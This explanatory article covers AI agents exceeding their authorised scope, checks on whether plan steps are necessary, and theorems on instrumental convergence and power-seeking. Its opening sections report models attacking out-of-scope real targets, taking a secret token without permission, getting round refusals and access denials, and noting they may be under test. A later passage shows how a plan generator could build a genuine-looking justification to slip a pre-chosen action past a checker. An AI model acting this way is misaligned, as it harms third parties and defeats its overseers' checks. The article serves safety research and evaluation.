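OpenAI described an early example in its September 2024 system card for the model o1. In a security exercise, the model's target was down because of a fault. The model gained access to the computer that hosted the exercise and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless in context, but also saw elements of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources.

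By 2026, agents had acted outside their permitted scope on the live internet during tests. AISI ran one cyber exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs (about 8 per cent) agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misuse filters AISI had switched off. OpenAI says the agents were allowed to attack certain simulated networks, and that their instructions named several systems as out of bounds. AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which let them reach real organisations but did not authorise the agents to act against them.

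OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests of restraint. Each figure is the percentage of runs or tasks in which a model did something it shouldn't have.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a refusal by a second model that reviews commands | 5 | 0 |
| Attempts to get round a warning or a denial of access | 64 | 19 |
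| Substantial attacks on an out-of-scope service during a very hard security task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Unintended outcomes in office software | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 |

The first three rows show the models at their highest reasoning setting. OpenAI ran those tests without the outer safeguards that customers' sessions have, and deliberately made several of them difficult. In the second test, the barriers mostly protected things of little importance. For the third, OpenAI set hard or impossible problems and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. It built this test after July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal security test and into the software platform Hugging Face. GPT-6 Astra left the planted target alone and solved 1.3 per cent of the problems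 legitimately.

The last row is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue from there while a language model simulated their tools' responses. A monitoring program then looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra.

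One of the 34 resembles the start of the PocketOS incident. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. The model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read workplace messages as that service, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission. The messages could help explain the duplicates, so taking the token would pass a link check. Searching for credentials was one of the behaviours that the monitor flagged more often for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor.

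OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the newer model is better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's report of 28 September found the opposite in a different test. AISI placed the models in simulated security exercises where they seemed to have internet access by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It measured how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which is an attack on software that other people build into their own. The targets were out of scope, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

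Clearer instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, includes AISI's first results for GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent rate is well below the later 29.2 per cent, perhaps because AISI developed the test further in between.

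GPT-6 Astra also tried to ask the user for permission 81 per cent of the time, which the two older models never did. It received automatic replies telling it to use its best judgement. It went ahead 27 per cent of the time, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If any reply made the authorisation fact true in a planning model, those runs would have satisfied the precondition.

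OpenAI and AISI may disagree partly because they measured different things. A model has to be capable as well as willing to complete a supply chain attack, so a weaker model can score low because it tries and fails. OpenAI's planted target was much easier to attack than the assigned problem, so that test depended more on willingness. Capability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models did.

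Both sets of results also depend on whether the model believed that the situation was real. GPT-6 Astra often considered in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes pointed out actual flaws in it. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the environment to be simulated, the 29.2 per cent would be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside a test. But models from other companies had earlier gone out of scope after wrongly describing real systems as simulated. The same uncertainty affects the reassuring figures. Apollo Research, a company that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way.

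## The warehouse plan built around an action chosen in advance

The PocketOS agent's plan needed Crane's token, but the staging task may not have needed it. People can also make a planner produce this kind of mismatch deliberately. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, by Benjamin Krarup and five colleagues (2021), describes how to take an action that a plan left out and build a new plan that depends on it. The method is meant to explain plans to the people who use them.

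For their paper, Krarup's group had 15 people look at plans in three scenarios and ask questions about them. About 90 per cent of the 168 questions were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. People asked why the plan included a certain action in 75 questions and why it left one out in 17. The group answers both kinds by changing the planning problem and planning again, so that the user can compare the new plan with the old one.

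### Setting up shelf 4

The paper's running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. The robots can't pass each other. In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves out of the way to shelf 2, while Jerry carries both pallets. This plan takes 20.003 minutes, the shortest possible time.

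Suppose a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. Neither pallet is going there, so it isn't clear what the user has in mind. The simplest answer is a plan that includes the action. The program adds a new fact, done(*a*), which only the chosen action *a* can make true, and extends the goal *G* to

*G*′ = *G* ∪ {done(*a*)}.

The planner then returns a plan in which Tom detours to shelf 4, sets it up and carries on as before. This plan has a cost of 23.004, and the detour contributes nothing to moving the pallets. A justification check against the original goal would reject the action, but a check against *G*′ would accept it, because *G*′ explicitly requires the action. A plan checker therefore has to take the goal from the person who set the task rather than from the plan generator.

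A user may not be satisfied with a plan that includes the action but makes no use of it. The paper's second method forces the action to contribute by marking everything that depends on it.

1. Every fact *p* gets a marked copy *p*′, which means that the chosen action helped to make *p* true.
2. The chosen action produces the marked copies of its effects along with the effects themselves.
3. Every other action gets extra versions, one for each of its preconditions. An extra version requires the marked copy of that precondition and produces marked copies of its own effects.
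4. At least one goal fact must carry a mark at the end.

If the goal facts are *g*₁ to *g*ₘ, the last requirement makes the new goal

*G* ∧ ((*g*₁ ∧ *g*₁′) ∨ … ∨ (*g*ₘ ∧ *g*ₘ′)).

The marks travel along causal links, so the plan must contain an unbroken chain of links from the chosen action to the goal. The planner now returns a plan that costs 29.003. Tom sets up shelf 4, fetches the first pallet from shelf 3, puts it down on shelf 4, picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6. Without the setup step, Tom couldn't put the pallet down on shelf 4, and the plan would fail at that point. Setting up shelf 4 therefore passes a test that removes one step at a time.

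The plan is still not perfectly justified, as the paper points out. Tom is already holding the pallet on arrival at shelf 4, so setting up the shelf, unloading and loading can all be removed together. The one-step test missed the refilled cup in the same way, and greedy justification would detect both cases.

### Looking for a use that no one can remove

The paper sketches a way to search for a better plan. The program forbids one of the actions in the removable group, plans again, and looks for removable groups in the new plan. It repeats this until it finds a plan in which the chosen action is perfectly justified, or until it has tried every group. Krarup's group leaves the full method to future work.

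The paper doesn't give a perfectly justified use of shelf 4, but its warehouse allows one. Jerry could carry the pallet to shelf 4, leave it there and back away, and Tom could take it on to shelf 6. Jerry never goes beyond shelf 4 in this plan, so the pallet can't arrive unless Tom has set up that shelf, whatever other steps are removed. Alternatively, Tom could pick up the pallet before anyone has set up shelf 6. Tom would then have to put the pallet down somewhere to free itself for the set-up, and shelf 4 would do. This plan needs shelf 4 only because Tom picked up the pallet too early.

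Some actions have no such use. If Tom could sound a horn, and no other action or goal required the noise, every plan would still work without the horn, so the search would find nothing. A request can also rule out every plan. In the paper, one user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 at a certain moment instead of loading the second pallet. If Tom loaded it, both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready, and neither could put its pallet down or set up a shelf, so they could not reach the goal.

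The planner may return an idle use of an action because a useful one would make the plan less efficient, because no useful one exists, or because the planner didn't find it.

The system confirms that each new plan is valid in the original planning model. The paper also notes that for any valid plan, some series of constraints rules out all the others, so someone who chooses the constraints can steer an ordinary planner to any valid plan. The paper does not discuss safety checks, so applying this to them is an inference. Suppose a plan generator favours some action for a reason unrelated to the task. It could search for a plan in which that action is fully justified and submit only that plan. The causal links would all be genuine, and the checker could not tell from them that the action was chosen before its justification was found.

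### The parcel and the master key

A step is needed by a plan if the plan can't reach the goal without it, even when other steps go too. Noor and Siddiqui mention a name for such steps, *plan action landmarks*. A step is needed by the goal if no plan at all can do without it. This is the stricter idea of a landmark action, which *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines as an action that every valid plan must carry out at some point. In symbols, *a* is a landmark action of planning problem Π if

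*a* ∈ π for every π in Plans(Π),

where Plans(Π) is the set of all valid plans. A landmark action is needed by every plan, but a step that one plan needs may be missing from another.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. It can go by road or take a shortcut through a private gate, which requires a master key that opens every door on the site.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
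|---|---|---|---|
| Collect parcel | robot and parcel at depot | robot has parcel | 1 |
| Obtain master key | robot at depot, key in cabinet | robot has key | 1 |
| Drive by road | robot at depot | robot at customer | 3 |
| Drive through gate | robot at depot, robot has key | robot at customer | 1 |
| Hand over | robot has parcel, robot at customer | parcel delivered | 1 |

The road plan is to collect the parcel, drive by road and hand it over, which costs 5. The gate plan also requires the key, but its drive is shorter, so it costs 4. The gate plan is perfectly justified because the robot can't pass the gate without the key, and the parcel doesn't arrive if any other step is removed. The removal tests don't cover the road, because driving by road isn't one of the gate plan's steps.

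Cleaning up the plan more thoroughly wouldn't help either. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp study how to remove redundant actions from a plan so that what remains has the lowest possible total cost. Their method would remove nothing from the gate plan. The gate plan also has the lowest cost of all possible plans, so even a planner that always finds an optimal plan would take the key.

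### Planning again without the key

A stronger check is to delete "obtain master key" from the planning model and run the planner again. It returns the road plan, and a single plan that works without the key proves that the goal doesn't need it. *ACPBench* similarly notes that a fact missing from even one plan in a collection can't be a landmark.

The 2021 paper uses the same method to explain why a plan includes an action. The method adds a fact that is true at the start and must be true at the end, and makes the action delete it, so no valid plan can contain the action. In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom goes to shelf 2 after setting up the shelves. Without that move, Tom can't use it to get out of Jerry's way and has to deliver the second pallet itself. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original, so the move was optional but saved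 time.

Forbidding only the action "obtain master key" may not keep the robot from getting the key. If the model also had an action for copying the master key at the same cost, the planner would copy it and go through the gate, and the checker still wouldn't find the road. To find it, the checker would have to forbid the fact "robot has key", for example as an avoid condition.

A goal can require special access without requiring any particular kind. Suppose the road is closed, and the robot can open the gate with either the master key or a code for that gate alone. Forbidding them one at a time shows that each is optional, but it would be the opposite error to conclude that the goal needs no special access, because no plan is left if the checker forbids both. Planning researchers call this kind of either-or requirement a disjunctive landmark. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) gives the example of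 a box that has to travel in one of two planes. "Box in plane 1 or plane 2" is a landmark, though neither option is a landmark by itself. In the parcel case, the code would meet the requirement without opening every other door on the site.

Replanning also depends on which alternatives the model includes. If whoever wrote the model had left out the road, the master key would count as a landmark action.

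### Comparing costs

A checker could instead reject a plan if another plan reaches the same goal at a lower cost. If the key costs *k*, the gate plan costs 3 + *k* and the road plan costs 5, so this check catches the gate plan only if *k* is more than 2. The checker would reject the gate plan if *k* were 3, but accept it if *k* were 1.

The key's time penalty, *k*, covers only the time it takes to get the key out of the cabinet, so it would be the same if the key opened a thousand more doors. To account for what else the key opens, someone would have to add a penalty *r* for holding it. The gate plan would then lose if *k* + *r* were more than 2, which means any *r* above 1 when *k* is 1. But the model provides no way to determine *r*, and a generator that sets these penalties itself could set *r* to zero.

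Comparing the cheapest plans with and without an action still gives useful information, because it puts a price on refusing the action.

| Action | Cost of plan with it | Cost of plan without it | Extra cost of doing without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom sets up shelf 4 | 23.004 | 20.003 | −3.001 |
| Tom moves to shelf 2 | 20.003 | 23.502 | 3.499 |
| Obtain master key, at a cost of 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Obtain master key, at a cost of 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
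| Collect parcel | 4 | no plan | infinite |

The warehouse figures are for the plans the planner found, and according to the paper, only the plan at 20.003 is optimal. A negative number means the plan would be better without the action, which is a good reason to ask why the generator included it. For a landmark action, the number is infinite.

Some of the same researchers have since worked on explaining such differences. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, a 2026 conference paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, also counts a missing plan as infinitely worse. It describes a program that ignores details of the problem until the two plans are equally good, then gives those details as the explanation. In the paper's example, a user wants a second truck to deliver a parcel, but that truck is too heavy for a bridge and must take a longer route.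 The difference disappears when the program ignores the bridge's weight limit, so the limit explains it.

One such detail for the delivery robot is the lock on the gate. If the gate were open, the optimal plan would have a cost of 3 whether or not the robot could have the key. A reviewer who knows this can see that the robot needs to get through only one gate, and could ask someone to open it instead of giving the robot a key to the whole site.

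### Comparing several plans

Some planners return many plans instead of one, either the *k* best or all those within a length or cost limit. A reviewer can then compare what the robot acquires in each. The parcel problem is small enough for a planner to list every valid plan.

| Plan | Cost | Robot ends up with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Collect parcel, obtain key, drive through gate, hand over | 4 | Yes |
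| Obtain key, collect parcel, drive through gate, hand over | 4 | Yes |
| Collect parcel, drive by road, hand over | 5 | No |
| Collect parcel, obtain key, drive by road, hand over | 6 | Yes |
| Obtain key, collect parcel, drive by road, hand over | 6 | Yes |

The third plan shows that the robot can deliver the parcel without acquiring anything. But a reviewer who asked for the two best plans would see only the first two, which differ only in the order of their first steps, and might conclude that the key was necessary. To check whether it is, the reviewer should compare plans that differ in what the robot acquires. The reviewer could ask for the best plan in which the robot ends up with the key and the best in which it doesn't.

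Counting plans can be misleading too. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, measure how common an action is as the share of plans up to length ℓ that contain it:

number of plans that contain *a* / number of all plans.

In their example, a researcher has to wake up, travel to a conference and give a talk, and may get ready first. Getting ready appears in one of the two plans, so its share is 0.5, while the other three actions appear in both and have a share of 1. The researchers' program, Planalyst, translates a planning problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each plan, which lets it count trillions of plans without listing them.

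The robot takes the master key in four of the five parcel plans, a share of 0.8, but in two of those four it then drives by road. A high share doesn't show that an action is close to necessary, because an action that is easy to add and never gets in the way can appear in most plans without being useful. An action is a landmark action only if its share is exactly 1, and even then only among plans up to the length limit. With a limit of three steps, the road plan is the only plan, so driving by road would look necessary.

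### How hard landmark actions are to identify

Deciding whether an action is a landmark is as hard as planning itself. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) proves that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve a PSPACE problem using memory that grows moderately with the problem's size, although it may take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

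The result also holds for actions. If each action also produces a fact that records its use, the action is a landmark exactly when that fact is. For the other direction, we can give any planning problem one extra action that achieves the whole goal at once. Every plan then contains the extra action if and only if the original problem had no plan. A fast method for identifying landmark actions would therefore quickly determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

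Limiting the length of plans makes the question easier. If the limit grows only moderately with the size of the problem, Speck and colleagues show that deciding whether an action occurs in some plan is NP-complete, and deciding whether it occurs in every plan is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For the master key, that proof is the road plan, which doesn't use the key. There may be no similarly short proof that an action is in every plan, so it will usually be easier to show that a step is optional than to show that it is necessary.

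There is also a quick test that ignores delete lists, so a fact stays true once any action has made it true. This never makes a goal harder to reach, so if the goal still can't be reached without a certain action, that action must be a landmark. The test identifies collecting the parcel as a landmark, but it can miss others. For example, a robot with enough charge for one trip has to recharge before a second, but the test ignores the loss of charge, so recharging looks optional. Hoffmann and colleagues use this kind of simplification to find landmark facts that guide a planner's search, where missing a few does little harm. A checker would make mistakes if it treated every action the test didn't identify as unnecessary.

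### Whether the robot should have the key

An optional step may still be sensible. If a checker accepted only landmark actions, it would let the robot collect the parcel and hand it over but not drive to the customer, because neither drive is in every plan. It would reject the road plan along with the gate plan. In the warehouse, it would reject Tom's move to shelf 2, which saved time and did no harm.

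The goal may also leave out things that the user cares about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* assumes that users want every suggested action to serve the goal, but acknowledges that a user may instead want to know whether the plan has room for extra actions or for goals they can't yet specify. Similarly, a site manager might want the robot to have the key because it will make ten deliveries through the gate. If each delivery starts from the depot with a new parcel and the return journeys aren't counted, ten deliveries cost 50 by road and 31 with the key, whereas the key saves only 1 on a single delivery.

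When the key turns out to be optional, a person should therefore decide whether the robot may use it, and the plan shouldn't be rejected automatically. The checker can show that person both plans and how much time the key would save. The person still has to find out which other doors the key opens, whether the robot would return it, and whether a code for the gate would work instead. If the gate's owner hasn't agreed to let the robot through, the robot should take the road, however much longer that takes.

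## The power-seeking theorems and whether gaining options is a means to most goals

The delivery robot did not need the master key because it could take the road. If the road were closed and the key were the only way through the gate, every plan for the delivery would include the key. Some researchers believe that a capable agent is nearly always in this position, because it has reason to gather resources and keep its options open whatever its final goal is. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Several theorems now support parts of it, but philosophers disagree about how much they prove.

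### The claim

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that gaining options is a means to most goals. As the philosopher Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, both expected a superintelligent agent to want to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if nobody knew its final goals. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of π will calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. Bostrom also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so being intelligent wouldn't make an agent want what people want.

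Bostrom infers that because these things would be useful to have, agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects the inference. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources.

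An early attempt at a proof, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), concerns resources. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes their model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The world consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent gets for the next step. An agent that cares about only one region can still have a use for resources from the others. Tarsney objects that a result built on such specific rules gives limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

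### Power as average success

The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which a machine-learning conference published in 2021.

The theorems describe an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function *R* assigns a reward to every state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward *t* steps away counts γ*ᵗ* times as much as one now. Let *V*\*(*s*, *R*) be the highest total the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. Turner and colleagues define the power of *s* as

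power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't influence that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals.

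For example, suppose an agent starts with a choice between going to A and staying there for good, or entering a hub. It can't stay in the hub, but it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

| Position | What the agent can still reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/2 |
| Hub | B, C or D | 3/4 |

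The average of one such random number is 1/2, and the average of the highest of three is 3/4.

The theorems also concern which action is best. If the agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited time, the one step it spends in the hub makes no difference, so only where it ends up matters. A, B, C and D are equally likely to have the highest reward, so A is the best choice with probability 1/4 and the hub is the best choice with probability 3/4. If the hub led to *k* places instead of three, it would be the best choice with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). The 3/4 result holds whenever the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, uniform or not, because ties then have probability zero.

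An impatient agent has less reason to enter the hub. With rewards *r*, and with *m* as the highest of the rewards in B, C and D, the hub is better if

*r*(A) < (1 − γ) · *r*(hub) + γ · *m*.

For uniform rewards, the probability of this is 1/2 + γ/4. It is 72.5 per cent when γ is 0.9. When γ is close to 0, it is close to 50 per cent, because the agent looks only one step ahead and the hub has no advantage over other states.

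### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on any particular distribution. They take a reward function and call the set of all its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states, an *orbit*. They say one action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the other is.

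For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to A, B, C and D. A gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, the 4 goes to B, C or D, which all lie beyond the hub, so going to the hub is the better choice.

The theorem for average reward requires a symmetry in which the long-run outcomes available through one action include a copy of those available through the other. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. In the example, swapping A and B turns {A} into {B}, which is part of {B, C, D}. The theorem also requires that these outcomes share no states with any others the agent could choose, and the example has no others.

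1. Take any reward function that makes A the best choice.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B.
3. B now has the highest reward, so entering the hub is best.
4. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so no two functions turn into the same one. At least as many functions in the orbit therefore favour the hub as favour A.

Swapping A with C or D gives further functions that favour the hub. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this kind of counting to get a stronger result. In its small test environment, an agent can shut down for good or move to a region with three other states where it could stay. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit. The count is the same as in the hub example, with shutdown in place of A. The paper suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, which has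 far more states, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues prove another version that holds at every discount rate, but it doesn't cover the hub. It requires the two sets of options to match step by step, and the stop in the hub has no counterpart on the way to A. They also warn that seeking power can be a detour for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few with very large rewards can give a state high power even if going elsewhere is better under most of them.

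### When the goal really needs the access

A plan checker usually knows the goal. Suppose the user wants the agent to end up in B. The only plan is to enter the hub and go to B, so entering the hub is a landmark action. The same holds for C or D. The step passes all four of Fink and Yang's tests. It also passes the stricter check of forbidding the step and planning again, because no other plan reaches the goal.

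In the master key example, the checker could find another route, and the PocketOS agent may have had another way to finish its staging task. Access was necessary in the first case, and possibly in the second, only because of the plan chosen. The hub is necessary whatever the plan, so a plan generator that proposes it represents the goal's requirements accurately.

Suppose the hub is an administrator account at a clinic. Anyone logged in to it can correct a patient's address, export every medical record or create new accounts. An agent that has to correct one address must log in, because the clinic's software offers no other way to do it. This creates a safety risk, because logging in also gives the agent access to every record.

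The checker might want to know how likely the agent is to misuse the account. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities,

odds of misuse after a pass = odds before · P(pass | misuse) / P(pass | no misuse).

Logging in passes in both cases, because the agent has to log in to correct the address, whatever it does afterwards. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and the odds don't change. A pass is evidence that the task needs the account, but not that giving the agent access is safe.

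A failed check would be more informative. If the clinic had asked the agent only to print the public opening hours, logging in as administrator would serve no purpose, and somebody should ask why the agent proposed it. The clinic could also make the administrator account unnecessary for correcting addresses by adding a form that does only that. The checker could then find the form as an alternative. Until someone builds it, the clinic has to decide whether correcting an address is worth the risk of using the administrator account.

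None of this depends on the agent having a random goal. An agent whose goal is to correct an address needs the account if the software offers no other way to do it. The theorems are relevant to how often a checker will face such cases, and the objections apply to that question.

### More choices are not always more resources

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he draws more cautious conclusions. He proves that in a one-off decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. A bias towards keeping options open appears only when one choice leads to further choices.

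Gallow's own example resembles the hub. Each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day it compares one prize with the best of the later ones, so it will probably wait. If there are four prizes and their values are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that it waits is again 3/4. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias towards preserving desires. For example, suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between *a* and *b* later, or change them so that it will choose *a*. If it also cares whether its desires have changed, there are three possible outcomes, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, it will keep its desires with probability 2/3.

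Some philosophers dispute even this bias. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to it.

Gallow's main objection is that having more choices isn't the same as having more resources, or even surviving. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play in the first round, because most possible sequences of choices begin with playing. Similarly, eliminating humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices, since people's decisions create many of the choices it faces. He concludes that the biases don't support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

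Tarsney, writing partly in reply to Gallow, represents a position by the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The table shows how the agent then chooses between positions X and Y.

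| How X compares with Y | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Above 1/2 |
| Every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the set that X offers | 1 |
| X offers a relabelled copy of every lottery in Y, and more | At least 1/2 |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the set that X offers | Above 1/2 |

"Strictly inside" means that X would let the agent shift the probabilities of any lottery in Y slightly in any direction. The hub matches the third row, since it doesn't offer A but does offer B, C and D. The guarantee there is only 1/2, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen X anyway. In Tarsney's example, Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and another that moves still more probability from outcome 1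 to outcome 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses Y, and one with the opposite preference chooses X, so the two choices are equally likely. In the hub, however, an agent that prefers A to B may still like C or D best, so the probability of choosing the hub is above 1/2, and it is 3/4 if there are no ties.

Survival matches the first row if a living agent can do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. Gallow's roulette example is consistent with this because its safe option keeps the agent alive but takes away its later choices, so neither option includes everything the other offers.

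Gallow complains that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, which makes its usefulness uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but points out that they matter in practice because an agent may be willing to give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position. In the second row's case, any such agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get X instead of Y.

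He also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility available to two kinds of agent.

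| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither position gives more power to both agents, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks this difficulty matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless they already expected to do very well or getting it required giving up a lot. In a world of many competing agents, where none can get close to such power, he expects instrumental convergence to be much less informative.

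### From wanting options to causing a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the theorems support fears that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He argues that showing power is useful falls far short of this, because agents would also have to be likely to pursue power so far that success would be catastrophic. For example, he says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

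One of Thorstad's objections concerns the counting in the theorems. He imagines adding a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the hub example, we could replace A with ten harmless rooms and let the agent choose one. With independent rewards, the probability that the hub is best falls from 3/4 to 3/13. But if the agent regards the ten rooms as equivalent, they share one reward and the probability stays at 3/4.

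Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Dreamland attracts agents, engineers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If agents see that its rooms are all alike, counting states doesn't reliably predict what they will do. A defender of the theorems could reply that only near-duplicates should be counted as one state, and that the world outside Dreamland contains many distinct outcomes. But the theorems don't determine which differences an agent will care about, so the defender needs evidence about the agent.

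Thorstad also doubts that permuted rewards describe goals an agent could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and swapping the values he places on these outcomes gives an agent with the opposite preference. This doesn't show that he could easily have been that agent, because his upbringing made one set of values much more likely than the other. Training could do the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

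More power for an agent doesn't necessarily mean less for people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. He thinks one agent's power is more likely to come at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. At the clinic, the agent could gain access to the records without anyone else losing access, but patients could still suffer if it exported the records.

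### Trained systems

An optimal policy collects the highest possible reward, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues state that their theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, Turner concluded that most goals conflict with ours, so an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". In the same year, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

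"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" extends the theory to decision procedures that aren't optimal. A procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a procedure that often but not always finds the highest reward might usually choose A when A has the highest reward and B when B does. The theory's argument, which swaps rewards between outcomes, can then work without optimality. But this result also counts possible parameter settings, and training doesn't choose among those settings at random. To predict what a particular system will do, a researcher still has to know which settings training is likely to produce.

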